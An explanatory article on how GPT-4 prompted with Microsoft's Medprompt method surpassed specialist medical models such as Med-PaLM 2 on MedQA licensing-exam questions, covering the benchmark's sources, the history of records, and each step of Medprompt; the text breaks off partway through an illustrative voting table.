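# How GPT-4 with engineered prompts overtook specialist medical models on licensing-exam questions

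## What were the exam questions, and what makes a model a specialist?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it can answer a question by continuing the text. In November 2023, a team at Microsoft reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had correctly answered 90.2% of the test questions in MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The previous best score, 86.5%, came from Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medical material. The Microsoft team did not train GPT-4 further and changed only the text sent to it with each question, using a method the team named Medprompt. The result was a surprise because most work on medical language models had relied on specialized training. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose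 Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) described a "prevalent assumption" that general models could not match specialists without intensive training in the specialty.

### The licensing examination

To practice medicine in the United States without supervision, a doctor has to pass all three parts of the USMLE, called Steps. Medical students usually take Step 1 after their preclinical years. It covers core knowledge such as pathology and physiology. They take Step 2, which covers diagnosis and patient management, at the end of medical school, and residency programs often consider the score when choosing whom to interview. Residents take Step 3, which tests how they apply that knowledge in unsupervised practice. Most of the examination is multiple choice, but Step 3 also includes 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case as it develops (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023,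 *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*).

The pass mark is usually given as 60%. USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, the examination program's guide to scoring, says that is roughly the share of questions a candidate must get right, though the exact share differs between Steps and between versions of the same Step. *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the examination, explains why the figure is only a rule of thumb. The scoring scale and the passing standard are not based on percent correct, and the board balances each version for content and difficulty. A real Step 1 paper has about 280 questions and a Step 3 paper about 503. A score of 60% on some other set of questions therefore doesn't show that a model would pass.

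### MedQA

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, with 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese. Later headlines refer to the English questions. After removing duplicates, the team split these at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development (adjusting a system before its final test) and 1,273 for the test.

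Almost every English question describes a patient. In a sample of 100, Jin and colleagues found only two that called for a single fact. In one published example, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination and recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells, but nothing grows when the laboratory cultures it. The options are lupus, tuberculosis, the bacterium that causes syphilis, and *Chlamydia trachomatis*, which is the correct answer. Another question describes a 57-year-old man with weakness down his right side, a wasted forearm and abnormal reflexes. The diagnosis, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, is not among the options. The candidate has to work it out and then recall that mutations in the SOD1 gene can cause it.

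The test set has two versions. The standard one has five options per question, and the other has four because Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random to stay within the fair-use rules of copyright law. The four-option version is easier. Blind guessing yields 25% instead of 20%, and in the earlier Microsoft study, Nori and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 81.4% on four options and 78.6% on five with the same style of prompt. The 90.2% and 86.5% scores are both for the four-option version.

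Most of MedQA's questions did not come from the USMLE. Jin and colleagues described their material as a mix of real and mock exams, but their appendix lists the sources for the English part as Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that sell or host preparation material. Yaneva and colleagues say that the vast majority of the questions came from preparation sites, though some were sample questions that the USMLE program had published. Real USMLE exams are secure, and none of the AI systems in the studies they reviewed had taken one. The exam program (USMLE, 2023) made the same objection in a public statement that February, adding that tests of this kind also leave out the simulations and questions with pictures or heart sounds. In the official self-assessment papers that the Microsoft team bought, 314 of 2,173 questions referred to an image or a chart, whereas MedQA has no questions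 with images to interpret, according to *OpenMedLM*, a later paper on prompting open models.

It is less clear whether MedQA is easier or harder than the real exam. Yaneva and colleagues warn only that the difficulty may differ. The one direct comparison on GPT-4 suggests that MedQA is, if anything, harder. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 81.4% on MedQA and 86.7% on both sets of official practice material, including the questions whose images it could not see. But that comparison used practice material rather than the live exam, and the published Step 3 samples are noticeably easier than a real paper. MedQA also combines all three Steps into one score, so the score does not correspond to a result on any of them.

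For Med-PaLM, the predecessor of Med-PaLM 2, Google researchers combined MedQA with other question sets in a suite called MultiMedQA, described in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. Nine of its sets are multiple choice: MedQA; MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams; PubMedQA, 500 research questions to answer with yes, no or maybe from a paper's abstract; and six subjects from a general test called MMLU (clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine). MedMCQA is by far the largest, with about 194,000 questions across 21 subjects, according to the paper that introduced it, *MedMCQA* (2022). The benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026) still includes it.

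### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

A language model's behavior depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights, also called parameters, are millions or billions of numbers set during training, and the prompt is the text a user supplies. Anyone adapting a model to medicine can change either one.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. In *BioMedLM*, Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) prepared their model for MedQA by joining each training question to each of its four options. They ran the four resulting texts through the model, and a small added component turned each result into a score. The option with the highest score counted as the model's answer. In the case of the man back from Cancun, if "lupus" scores above "chlamydia", the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the correct order more likely next time. Many thousands of such corrections change the model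 for every later user.

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so its effect lasts only as long as the prompt. In their first study of GPT-4, Nori and colleagues used a template that opens with the line "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about medical knowledge." Five solved questions come next, then the new question with its options, and finally the word "Answer" and an opening parenthesis. The most likely continuation is a letter, which is the model's answer. Placing solved examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting, or five-shot when there are five; a prompt without any is zero-shot. On four-option MedQA, the five examples raised GPT-4's score from 78.9% to 81.4%.

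Fine-tuning requires much more than prompting in practice. It takes access to the model's weights, or a supplier willing to do the work, plus computing time and training examples. Prompting requires only the ability to send text to the model, though a long prompt takes more computation each time it is used.

Here, a specialist model is one trained specially for a single field, either by continuing to train a general model on text from that field or by training on such text from the beginning. *BioBERT* (2019) took the first route. It started with the weights of BERT, a general model that Google had trained on Wikipedia and books, and continued training on biomedical papers for 23 days on eight graphics processors. A generalist model has had no such special training, but it may still have been trained on a lot of medical text. The Pile, a well-known general training corpus, contains many biomedical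 papers alongside web pages and computer code.

### Why specialist training was the default

The best early argument for training on medical text alone came from Microsoft. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020), Gu, Tinn and colleagues presented PubMedBERT, a model they trained from scratch on abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. Two of them, Naoto Usuyama and Hoifung Poon, later helped write the Medprompt paper.

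Gu and colleagues started their argument with vocabulary. A language model handles text in pieces from a fixed list, and a list compiled from Wikipedia and books lacks many medical words. BERT splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e", and it breaks "acetyltransferase" into seven fragments. The fragments have no medical meaning, so a small model has to use part of its limited capacity to combine them. BioBERT took both its list and its starting weights from BERT. Gu and colleagues also argued that general text helps most in fields with little text of their own, but PubMed already held more than 30 million abstracts. Their model improved on earlier ones across a suite of 13 biomedical datasets.

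Other groups followed. *LinkBERT* (2022) included a biomedical version, BioLinkBERT, whose training also drew on the citations between PubMed papers. A successor, DRAGON, added a database of medical concepts to the training data. *BioGPT* (2022) introduced a text-generating model trained on 15 million PubMed abstracts. BioMedLM, which Stanford researchers and the company MosaicML released in December 2022, was the largest model in this line, with 2.7 billion parameters.

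Their scores on MedQA now look very low. PubMedBERT came out two months before MedQA did, so its paper has no score for it; on MedMCQA a fine-tuned version reached 43.0%. BioGPT's record in question answering was on PubMedQA, where it reached 81.0% with extra training data. For the others, and for general models of similar size, the four-option results are these:

| Model | Parameters | Main training text | MedQA score | Reported by |
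|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | – | – | 25.0% | – |
| BERT-base | 110 million | General | 34.3% | Jin and colleagues |
| BioBERT-large | about 340 million | General, then biomedical | 36.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | General | 37.7% | Bolton and colleagues |
| BioLinkBERT | 340 million | Biomedical | 45.1% | Bolton and colleagues |
| DRAGON | 360 million | Biomedical | 47.5% | Bolton and colleagues |
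| BioMedLM | 2.7 billion | Biomedical | 50.3% | Bolton and colleagues |
| BioMedLM, also fine-tuned on MedMCQA | 2.7 billion | Biomedical | 54.7% | Bolton and colleagues |

In 2020, training on medical text made almost no difference to scores on this test. Jin and colleagues found that the smaller BioBERT did no better than BERT of the same size (34.1% against 34.3%). BioBERT-large beat a large general model by 1.7 points, or about 22 of the 1,273 questions, which is not much more than luck could produce. A keyword search through 18 medical textbooks, with no language model, scored 36.1%. The models received passages from the same search, but when two doctors checked the results for 100 questions, they found nothing useful for 68 of them.

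The comparison between BioMedLM and GPT-Neo is much better evidence for specialist training. The two models have the same number of parameters and a similar design, and Bolton and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same questions. BioMedLM scored 12.6 points higher on MedQA, a difference of about 160 questions, and 8.3 points higher on PubMedQA. GPT-Neo's training data, the Pile, also included PubMed text, but only as about an eighth of the total. At this size, then, concentrating the training on one field improved scores substantially. Part of the gain came from vocabulary, as Gu and colleagues would have predicted. In a trial with much smaller models, a word list compiled from PubMed raised MedQA scores by about two points by itself.

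BioMedLM had attractions besides accuracy. A hospital could run it on its own machines without sending patient data to an outside company, and could find out exactly what the model was trained on.

All of this evidence came from small models, however, and general models were growing much faster. In the first version of *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (July 2022), Liévin, Hother and colleagues tested InstructGPT, a general OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on MedQA with a bare zero-shot prompt and no fine-tuning. It scored 46.0%, against 44.6% for BioLinkBERT, the best fine-tuned model of the BERT type in their comparison. It also led by about a point on MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The margins were thin, and BioMedLM beat InstructGPT's MedQA score within months. But InstructGPT reached that score without any training on MedQA's 10,178 practice questions. Its size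 seems to have made this possible, since a much smaller model from the same OpenAI family never scored above 27.9%, barely better than guessing.

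## How did the lead change hands between December 2022 and November 2023?

BioMedLM set the best published MedQA score, 50.3%, in December 2022, but Google researchers reported 67.6% that same month with Flan-PaLM, a general model. Over the next eleven months, the lead passed between specialist and general models four more times. When Medprompt put GPT-4 ahead in November 2023, a general model held the record for the third time in a year.

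| Date | System | Kind | Prompting | MedQA score | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Generalist | Vote over 11 chains of thought | 67.6% | Yes |
| December 2022 | Med-PaLM (exam trial) | Specialist | Vote over chains of thought | 67.2% | No |
| March 14, 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, as announced | Specialist | No details given | 85% | Yes |
| March 20, 2023 | GPT-4 | Generalist | Five random examples | 81.4% | No |
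| April 12, 2023 | GPT-4-base | Generalist, never released | Five random examples | 86.1% | Yes |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, unified model | Specialist | Ensemble refinement | 85.4% | No |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, tuned only on MedQA | Specialist | Best of several methods | 86.5% | Yes |
| November 28, 2023 | GPT-4 | Generalist | Medprompt | 90.2% | Yes |

### Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM

Google built Flan-PaLM from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, 200 times as many as BioMedLM. Google first trained PaLM on web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, computer code and social media, then trained it further on a wide range of tasks phrased as instructions, a step called instruction tuning.

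Much of Flan-PaLM's score came from its size. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the Google team tested three sizes of the model with five solved examples in the prompt. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 35.4%, the one with 62 billion 46.1%, and the largest 60.3%. The middle version did worse than BioMedLM despite being more than 20 times its size, so specialist training helped a great deal until general models became very large.

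The rest of the gain came from prompting. Adding written reasoning, known as chains of thought, to the examples in the prompt did not change the largest model's score of 60.3%. The team then had the model answer each question 11 times, with some randomness in the reasoning, and took the most common answer. This technique, called self-consistency, raised the score to 67.6%.

Flan-PaLM may not have been a pure generalist. The Google team treated MedQA as unfamiliar to the model, but Nori and colleagues later wrote that it had been fine-tuned on parts of the benchmark datasets.

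Google built Med-PaLM to fix a different weakness, the quality of Flan-PaLM's long answers to ordinary people's health questions. Clinicians found only 61.9% of those answers in line with scientific consensus. Google wanted to improve them without the expense of retraining the model's 540 billion parameters, so it kept the parameters fixed and trained a "soft prompt" instead. A language model converts each piece of text in its prompt into a list of numbers, 18,432 of them in PaLM's case. A soft prompt consists of such lists directly, and they need not correspond to any words. Med-PaLM's had 100 lists, or about 1.84 million trainable numbers, roughly three for every million model parameters. Five clinicians supplied the training material, 40 questions with example answers. After this training, clinicians judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers to be in line with consensus, about the same share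 as for answers written by clinicians.

None of those 40 examples was an exam question. The 67.2% score often quoted for Med-PaLM came from a separate preliminary experiment, in which the team trained a soft prompt on MedQA and other multiple-choice sets. That version got about five fewer questions right than Flan-PaLM without the soft prompt. Medical tuning had greatly improved the long answers but had no measurable effect on the exam score.

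Google Research describes Med-PaLM as the first AI system to exceed the 60% pass mark on USMLE-style questions, although Flan-PaLM scored slightly higher in the same paper. At about the same time, Liévin and colleagues got 60.2% from another general model, OpenAI's Codex, by combining 100 chains of thought for each question.

### GPT-4 with a plain prompt

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 at its annual health event on March 14, 2023. In *Our latest health AI research updates* (2023), Yossi Matias and Greg Corrado wrote that it had scored 85% on medical exam questions and performed at an "expert" doctor level. They also reported that clinicians and other reviewers had tested it against 14 criteria, including accuracy and possible harm, and found significant gaps in its answers. They did not explain how Google had built the model or prompted it on the exam questions.

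Six days later, the Microsoft team published its first study of GPT-4. Nori and colleagues wanted to know how well the model did without special effort, so they used a plain five-shot template from Google and picked the examples for each question at random from the rest of the dataset. They also restricted the output to a single letter, so the model could not reason in writing.

Under these conditions GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 53.6% with the same kind of prompt, and Flan-PaLM had scored 60.3% with a similar one. GPT-4 beat Flan-PaLM's best result by almost 14 points, using one short answer per question where Flan-PaLM had used 11 long ones. It was still behind the 85% Google had just announced.

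The study mainly tested the models on official USMLE practice material. GPT-4 scored 86.65% on the self-assessment papers and 86.7% on the 376 published sample questions, while GPT-3.5 scored 53.6% and 58.8%. According to the detailed results, GPT-4's averages came from prompts with five examples, although the study's introduction calls them zero-shot. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 83.8% and 84.3%.

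GPT-4 scored 89.5% on self-assessment questions that needed only text and 69.7% on those that referred to an image or chart it could not see. It scored far above chance on the second group because the answer can often be worked out from the written history. One question described a man who had had heartburn for ten years, mostly after late or spicy meals, and included a photograph of his esophagus. GPT-4 chose the correct cause from the history alone.

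GPT-4's confidence was also a much better guide to its accuracy than GPT-3.5's. When GPT-4 assigned an answer a probability of about 96%, the answer was correct 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

Two small experiments in the same study found little benefit from changing the prompt. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not improve its results on the sample exam. Replacing the random examples with ones chosen by Google's clinicians raised the MedQA score by only about one point, to 82.3%, and slightly lowered the scores on MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Medprompt, which achieved better results in November, also used written reasoning and selected examples, but in a different form.

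### Why the unreleased GPT-4 did better

On April 12, the Microsoft team added results for GPT-4-base, which is GPT-4 after the first of its two training phases. In that phase, the model learned to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to help it follow instructions and avoid harmful output. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

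With five random examples in its prompt, GPT-4-base scored 86.1% on MedQA, 4.7 points more than the released model and higher than the only figure Google had by then given for Med-PaLM 2. A model with no medical fine-tuning and a very plain prompt therefore held the record for a few weeks, though the public could not use it.

The drop from the base model to the released one was surprising because OpenAI had found no such effect on exams in general. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average score on multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. But results varied by exam, and on a set of self-assessment questions for doctors, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

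Other researchers have seen similar losses and call them an "alignment tax". In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), a model's translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse as RLHF went on, while its answers scored higher on the measure the training was meant to improve. The researchers treated this as a kind of forgetting, in which adjusting a model's weights for one purpose can disturb what those weights did before.

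Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation for GPT-4, though. On all six official practice papers, the gap between the base and released models was smaller with five examples in the prompt than with none. On the Step 2 self-assessment paper, it shrank from 5.9 points to 2.0. Five questions about unrelated patients could hardly restore lost medical facts. More likely, the released model still had some of the knowledge but was worse at answering with a single letter when it had no examples to follow. OpenAI has published too little about the training to determine whether this is right.

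Reinforcement learning also doesn't always have this drawback. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), later models trained to reason at length did better than their base models at recalling structured knowledge.

### How Google built Med-PaLM 2

In May, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) published the full account of Med-PaLM 2, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. They had changed the underlying model, the medical training and the prompting at the same time.

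The new underlying model was PaLM 2, the general-purpose successor to PaLM. This time the team changed the model's own weights instead of adding a soft prompt. The training material came from five of the question sets in MultiMedQA:

| Training set | Type of question | Examples | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing style | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 182,822 | 37.5% |
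| HealthSearchQA | Common health searches | 45 | 17.6% |
| LiveQA | Questions from the public | 10 | 3.9% |
| MedicationQA | Questions about medicines | 9 | 3.5% |

The team chose each set's share of the training by trial, not in proportion to its size. MedMCQA has 18 times as many questions as MedQA but received the same share, so each MedQA question counted for 18 times as much. The three sets of consumer questions contained 64 examples in total but made up a quarter of the training, because the team also wanted the model to write good long answers. Shares based on size would have given these sets almost no part in the training.

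The new prompting method, ensemble refinement, builds on the voting that had worked for Flan-PaLM. For each exam question, it has three steps:

1. The model receives the question after several solved examples with written reasoning. It produces 11 separate drafts, each with an explanation and an answer.
2. The team's program adds all 11 drafts to the original prompt and asks the model for a refined explanation and answer. It repeats this step 33 times.
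3. The most common of the 33 refined answers becomes the final answer.

The second step distinguishes ensemble refinement from a simple vote. Suppose that, for the man back from Cancun, seven drafts chose lupus and four chose chlamydia. A vote over the drafts would return lupus. In ensemble refinement, the model also receives the drafts' explanations, and if the case for chlamydia is stronger, most of the refined answers may still choose it, which would be correct. The method requires 44 calls to the model for a single question.

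Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA with five plain examples, slightly below GPT-4's score with a similar prompt. Chains of thought and a simple vote raised its score to 83.7%, and ensemble refinement raised it to 85.4%. Ensemble refinement beat the plain prompt on seven of the nine multiple-choice sets, but it lowered the score on PubMedQA from 79.2% to 75.0% and also did worse on professional medicine.

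The 85.4% came from what Singhal and colleagues called the unified model, which they trained on all five sets. The more famous 86.5%, the record exam score, came from a version they fine-tuned only on MedQA and did not prepare for consumer questions. For long answers, the paper mainly evaluated the unified model.

### A lead of five questions

Med-PaLM 2's score of 86.5% on 1,273 questions means about 1,101 correct answers, five more than GPT-4-base's 86.1%. Singhal and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in the score of Med-PaLM 2's unified model after removing a dozen questions that overlapped with its training text, and got 85.3%, with a range from 83.4% to 87.3%. A different set of similar questions could easily have moved the score by a point or more, so a difference of 0.4 points cannot show which model was better. The unified model answered about nine fewer questions correctly than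 GPT-4-base.

The other test sets did not show a clear leader either. Counting Google's best result on each of the nine sets, Med-PaLM 2 led on four, GPT-4-base led on four, and they tied on clinical knowledge. Singhal and colleagues had a stronger case against the publicly released GPT-4. They pointed out that it had lost accuracy during alignment training, whereas Med-PaLM 2 had kept a high exam score while also learning to write long medical answers. On MedQA, the unified model scored four points higher than the released GPT-4, though with much more elaborate prompting.

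### Medprompt

The Microsoft team's second paper removed that advantage. Medprompt combined examples matched to each question, reasoning written by GPT-4, and a vote over five answers. With it, GPT-4 scored 90.2% and answered about 47 more questions correctly than the best version of Med-PaLM 2. Its error rate was 27% lower, at 9.8% compared with 13.5%. This gap was too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, unlike the five-question gap in the spring.

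GPT-4 with Medprompt also matched or beat Med-PaLM 2's best published result on each of the other eight sets. The two systems tied on professional medicine at 95.2%, and GPT-4 led on PubMedQA by 82.0% to 81.8%, a difference of one question out of 500. Its lead was larger on MedMCQA, at 6.8 points across 4,183 test questions.

Almost all of the competing results first appeared in preprints and announcements. *Nature* published the Med-PaLM paper on July 12, 2023, after GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 had both far surpassed Med-PaLM's exam results. *Nature Medicine* published the Med-PaLM 2 paper (Singhal, Tu et al., 2025) on January 8, 2025, more than a year after Medprompt appeared.

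## How does Medprompt work, step by step?

Medprompt uses a program to select the text sent to GPT-4 and combine the replies. In the first phase, run only once, GPT-4 works through a set of training questions in writing, and the program keeps the solutions that reach the correct answer. In the second phase, repeated for every test question, the program finds the five most similar solved questions and puts them in the prompt. It then asks GPT-4 for an answer five times, with the options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer as the final one.

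### The full procedure

Nori and colleagues published Medprompt as an algorithm of about 20 lines. The first part prepares the examples:

1. Take a set of questions with known answers. Convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Send each question to GPT-4 with its options, and ask for a chain of thought followed by an answer.
3. Compare GPT-4's answer with the official one.
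4. If they match, store the question, its embedding, the chain of thought and the answer. If they differ, discard the question.

The second part answers a test question:

5. Convert the test question into an embedding, using the same embedding model.
6. Find the five stored questions whose embeddings are closest to it.
7. Start a prompt with those five questions, each followed by its chain of thought and answer.
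8. Shuffle the options of the test question, add the question to the end of the prompt, and have GPT-4 write a chain of thought and an answer.
9. Repeat step 8, with a new shuffle each time, until there are five answers.
10. Translate each letter back into the option it stood for in that round, and return the most common option.

### Where the ideas came from

The three main ingredients were already in the research literature. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model solves harder problems when the examples in its prompt include intermediate reasoning. With just eight such examples, PaLM set a record on a collection of math word problems, overtaking a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that had a second program checking its answers. Prompting had therefore beaten fine-tuning before, although PaLM was also much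 larger than GPT-3.

The vote comes from self-consistency, which Google had already used with Flan-PaLM. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to replace the usual practice of building a single chain of thought from the most likely word at each point. It needed no further training or extra work from human experts.

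Dynamic few-shot selection, which means choosing new examples for each test question, goes back to experiments on GPT-3. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that the model's results depended on the examples in the prompt. Choosing the training questions most similar to the test question worked much better than choosing at random, sometimes even with fewer examples. Results also improved when there were more training questions to choose from.

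Medprompt combined these ideas with two changes. GPT-4 wrote the chains of thought for the examples, a job Google had given to clinicians, and the program shuffled the answer options before each vote.

### Preparing the examples

One question in the paper describes a 22-year-old marathon runner who has pain in his right ribs on long runs. His heart and lungs are normal, but an examination finds an "exhalation dysfunction" at ribs 4 and 5. The question comes from osteopathic medicine, in which practitioners treat joints and muscles by hand. The candidate must choose the most useful muscle for correcting the problem by a "direct method" from (A) the anterior scalene, (B) the latissimus dorsi, (C) the pectoralis minor and (D) the quadratus lumborum. The correct answer is C.

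In the preparation phase, the program sends GPT-4 this question in a simple template with no solved examples. The template has a heading for the question, the four options, and a heading for the answer. It calls for an explanation followed by a closing sentence that begins "Therefore, the answer is" and gives a letter, so that the program can find the letter automatically.

In its explanation, GPT-4 first considered the muscles between the ribs, noted that they were not among the options, and chose the pectoralis minor (C) because it attaches to the third, fourth and fifth ribs. Since C matches the official answer, the program stores the question and the explanation.

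Singhal and colleagues had used the same question in a prompt for Med-PaLM 2, with an expert's one-sentence explanation that only the pectoralis minor, of the four muscles, is attached to those ribs. GPT-4's explanations were generally longer and more detailed than the experts'. They also required no expert time, so the program could produce thousands of them. Written reasoning added more to the score than any other part of Medprompt, according to the breakdown that accompanied *The Power of Prompting*, Microsoft's announcement of the method.

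The paper leaves open some details that anyone rebuilding the method has to settle, including which questions to prepare. Nori and colleagues refer repeatedly to the training set, which for MedQA has 10,178 questions, but their algorithm takes "development data" as its input. Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, rebuilt Medprompt with openly available models and took the source to be the validation set, another name for the development set, which has only 1,272 questions. Nori and colleagues more likely meant the training set, since they mention it so often.

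Nori and colleagues also shuffled the answer options of the training questions "some number of times" and had GPT-4 write a new chain of thought for each order. They do not give the number, and the simplest choice is to ask each question once.

The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of step 2. According to the background section and the caption to the runner's question, GPT-4 received the correct answer with the question and only had to explain it. According to the algorithm and the detailed description, GPT-4 had to find the answer itself, and the program checked it afterwards. Under the first description, the check would remove almost nothing, because a model that already has the answer will nearly always end with it. The printed template has no place for the correct answer, which supports the second description.

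In *STaR*, an earlier method, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) first had a model attempt each question without help and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for the reasoning again. They then fine-tuned the model on the collected reasoning, whereas Medprompt only places such reasoning in the prompt.

### What the answer check removes and what it misses

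Medprompt checks each answer against the official one in the dataset, so nobody has to read the explanations to check the reasoning. This works if wrong reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.

Medprompt discards chains of thought that reach a wrong answer, and a small study of an older model suggests that this removes most of the faulty reasoning. Liévin and colleagues had a medical expert read 50 chains that InstructGPT had written for USMLE-style questions. An incorrect reasoning step appeared in 29 of the 34 chains that reached a wrong answer and in two of the 16 that reached the right one. Medprompt's check would therefore have removed 29 of the 31 faulty chains. It would also have removed five chains in which the expert found no incorrect step, which does no harm when there are thousands more. But two of the 16 remaining chains, or one in eight, would still have been faulty. The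 share is probably lower for GPT-4, a much stronger model.

Medprompt keeps faulty reasoning if it happens to reach the right answer. On a four-option question, even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

The paper's example shows how this can happen. In explaining its choice for the runner, GPT-4 wrote that the pectoralis minor can pull the ribs down during exhalation and so could help with an exhalation dysfunction. In fact, the muscle is useful because it can pull the ribs up. According to StatPearls, a medical reference for clinicians, ribs with this problem are stuck in the lowered position and cannot rise when the patient breathes in. In the treatment for ribs 3 to 5, the patient takes a breath, holds it, and pushes one arm toward the opposite hip while the practitioner resists, which makes the muscle contract. GPT-4's explanation passed despite the error because its answer,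 C, was correct.

Explanations written by people can have the same fault. Another of the expert examples for Med-PaLM 2 describes a widow who is sad and sleeps badly. She also checks her door lock five times before going out and counts five pieces of toilet paper before using them. The question asks which neurotransmitter her medication should target. The answer is serotonin, and the main clue is her rituals, which suggest obsessive-compulsive disorder. The expert's explanation never mentions the rituals and bases the choice of serotonin on its effects on mood and digestion.

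A flawed explanation in the prompt may do little damage, since it still shows GPT-4 how to weigh the options and finish with a letter. The risk that GPT-4 will repeat the mistake is greatest when the test question is closely related to the flawed example. Medprompt increases this risk by choosing related examples, so the explanation of the runner's ribs would appear mainly in prompts for questions about ribs.

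The check also leaves the stored questions easier than the original set. If GPT-4 answered the training questions as accurately as it had answered the test questions with a plain prompt, the program would keep about 8,300 of the 10,178 and discard about 1,900, mostly ones that are hard for GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues introduced their hints to recover such questions, but Medprompt doesn't use hints.

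### Finding the five closest questions

The runner's question can also illustrate the second phase if we now treat it as a test question. The program would first have to remove it from the stored examples, because otherwise the closest match would be the question itself, with the answer attached.

To compare two questions, Medprompt uses the cosine distance between their embeddings:

dist(q, Q) = 1 − (q · Q) / (‖q‖ ‖Q‖)

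Here Q is the embedding of the test question and q is the embedding of a stored one. To calculate q · Q, the program multiplies the numbers at each matching position in the two lists and adds up the results. The length of a list, written ‖q‖ for q, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by both lengths makes the distance depend only on the directions of the lists. The distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

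Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the runner's question has the embedding (3, 4), a stored question about a rower's sore ribs has (4, 3), and one about a child's rash has (4, −3). All three have length 5. For the rower's question, q · Q = 12 + 12 = 24, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For the rash question, q · Q = 12 − 12 = 0, so the distance is 1. The program would choose the rower's question first because its distance is smaller.

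Medprompt used text-embedding-ada-002, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, to produce its embeddings. The choice of embedding model does not seem to be critical. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues tried four in their version of Medprompt, which used an open medical model with 8 billion parameters to answer the questions. MedQA scores ranged from 67.2% to 70.2%, and no embedding model was best on all four test sets. One based on PubMedBERT, the small specialist model from 2020, came within about half a point of a general model more than 60 times its size.

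Google's prompts for Med-PaLM 2 used a fixed set of examples instead. In the set of five that included the runner, two were about osteopathic treatment, and the same five would appear before a question on childhood leukemia. Medprompt would choose five examples similar to that question, probably including some about blood disorders or sick children. Such examples can help the model recall relevant facts as well as show it the format. They come with official answers, so Medprompt does use medical exam data, although it does not train GPT-4 on these examples.

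Similar examples do not always help, however. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* tested two versions of Medprompt, one with the closest examples and one with random ones, on clinical decision-making tasks.

In this 2025 study, the closest examples did not consistently beat the random ones. With the closest examples, ChatGPT 4o's score on differential diagnosis (listing the conditions a patient might have) fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, possibly because patients with similar symptoms can have different diseases, so a close match can suggest the wrong diagnosis. These tasks differ from exam questions, so the result may not apply to MedQA.

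### Five answers and a vote

The program adds the runner's question to the prompt after the five solved questions. GPT-4 follows the pattern of these examples and writes an explanation, then the letter of its answer. A setting called temperature adds some randomness to its choice of words, so the explanation differs from one round to the next. Before each round, the program also shuffles the four answer options in the runner's question but leaves the five examples unchanged.

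The answers in this table are invented to show how the vote works:

| Round | A | B | C | D | GPT-4's letter | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anterior scalene | Latissimus dorsi | Pectoralis minor | Quadratus lumborum | C | Pectoralis minor |
| 2 | Pectoralis minor | Quadratus lumborum | Anterior scalene | Latissimus dorsi | A | Pectoralis minor |
| 3 | Latissimus dorsi | Anterior scalene | Quadratus lumborum | Pectoralis minor | B | Anterior scalene |
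| 4 | Quadratus lumborum | Pectoralis minor | Latissimus dorsi | Anterior scalene | B | Pectoralis minor |
| 5 | Anterior scalene | Quadratus lumborum | Latissimus dorsi | Pectoralis minor | A | Anterior scalene |

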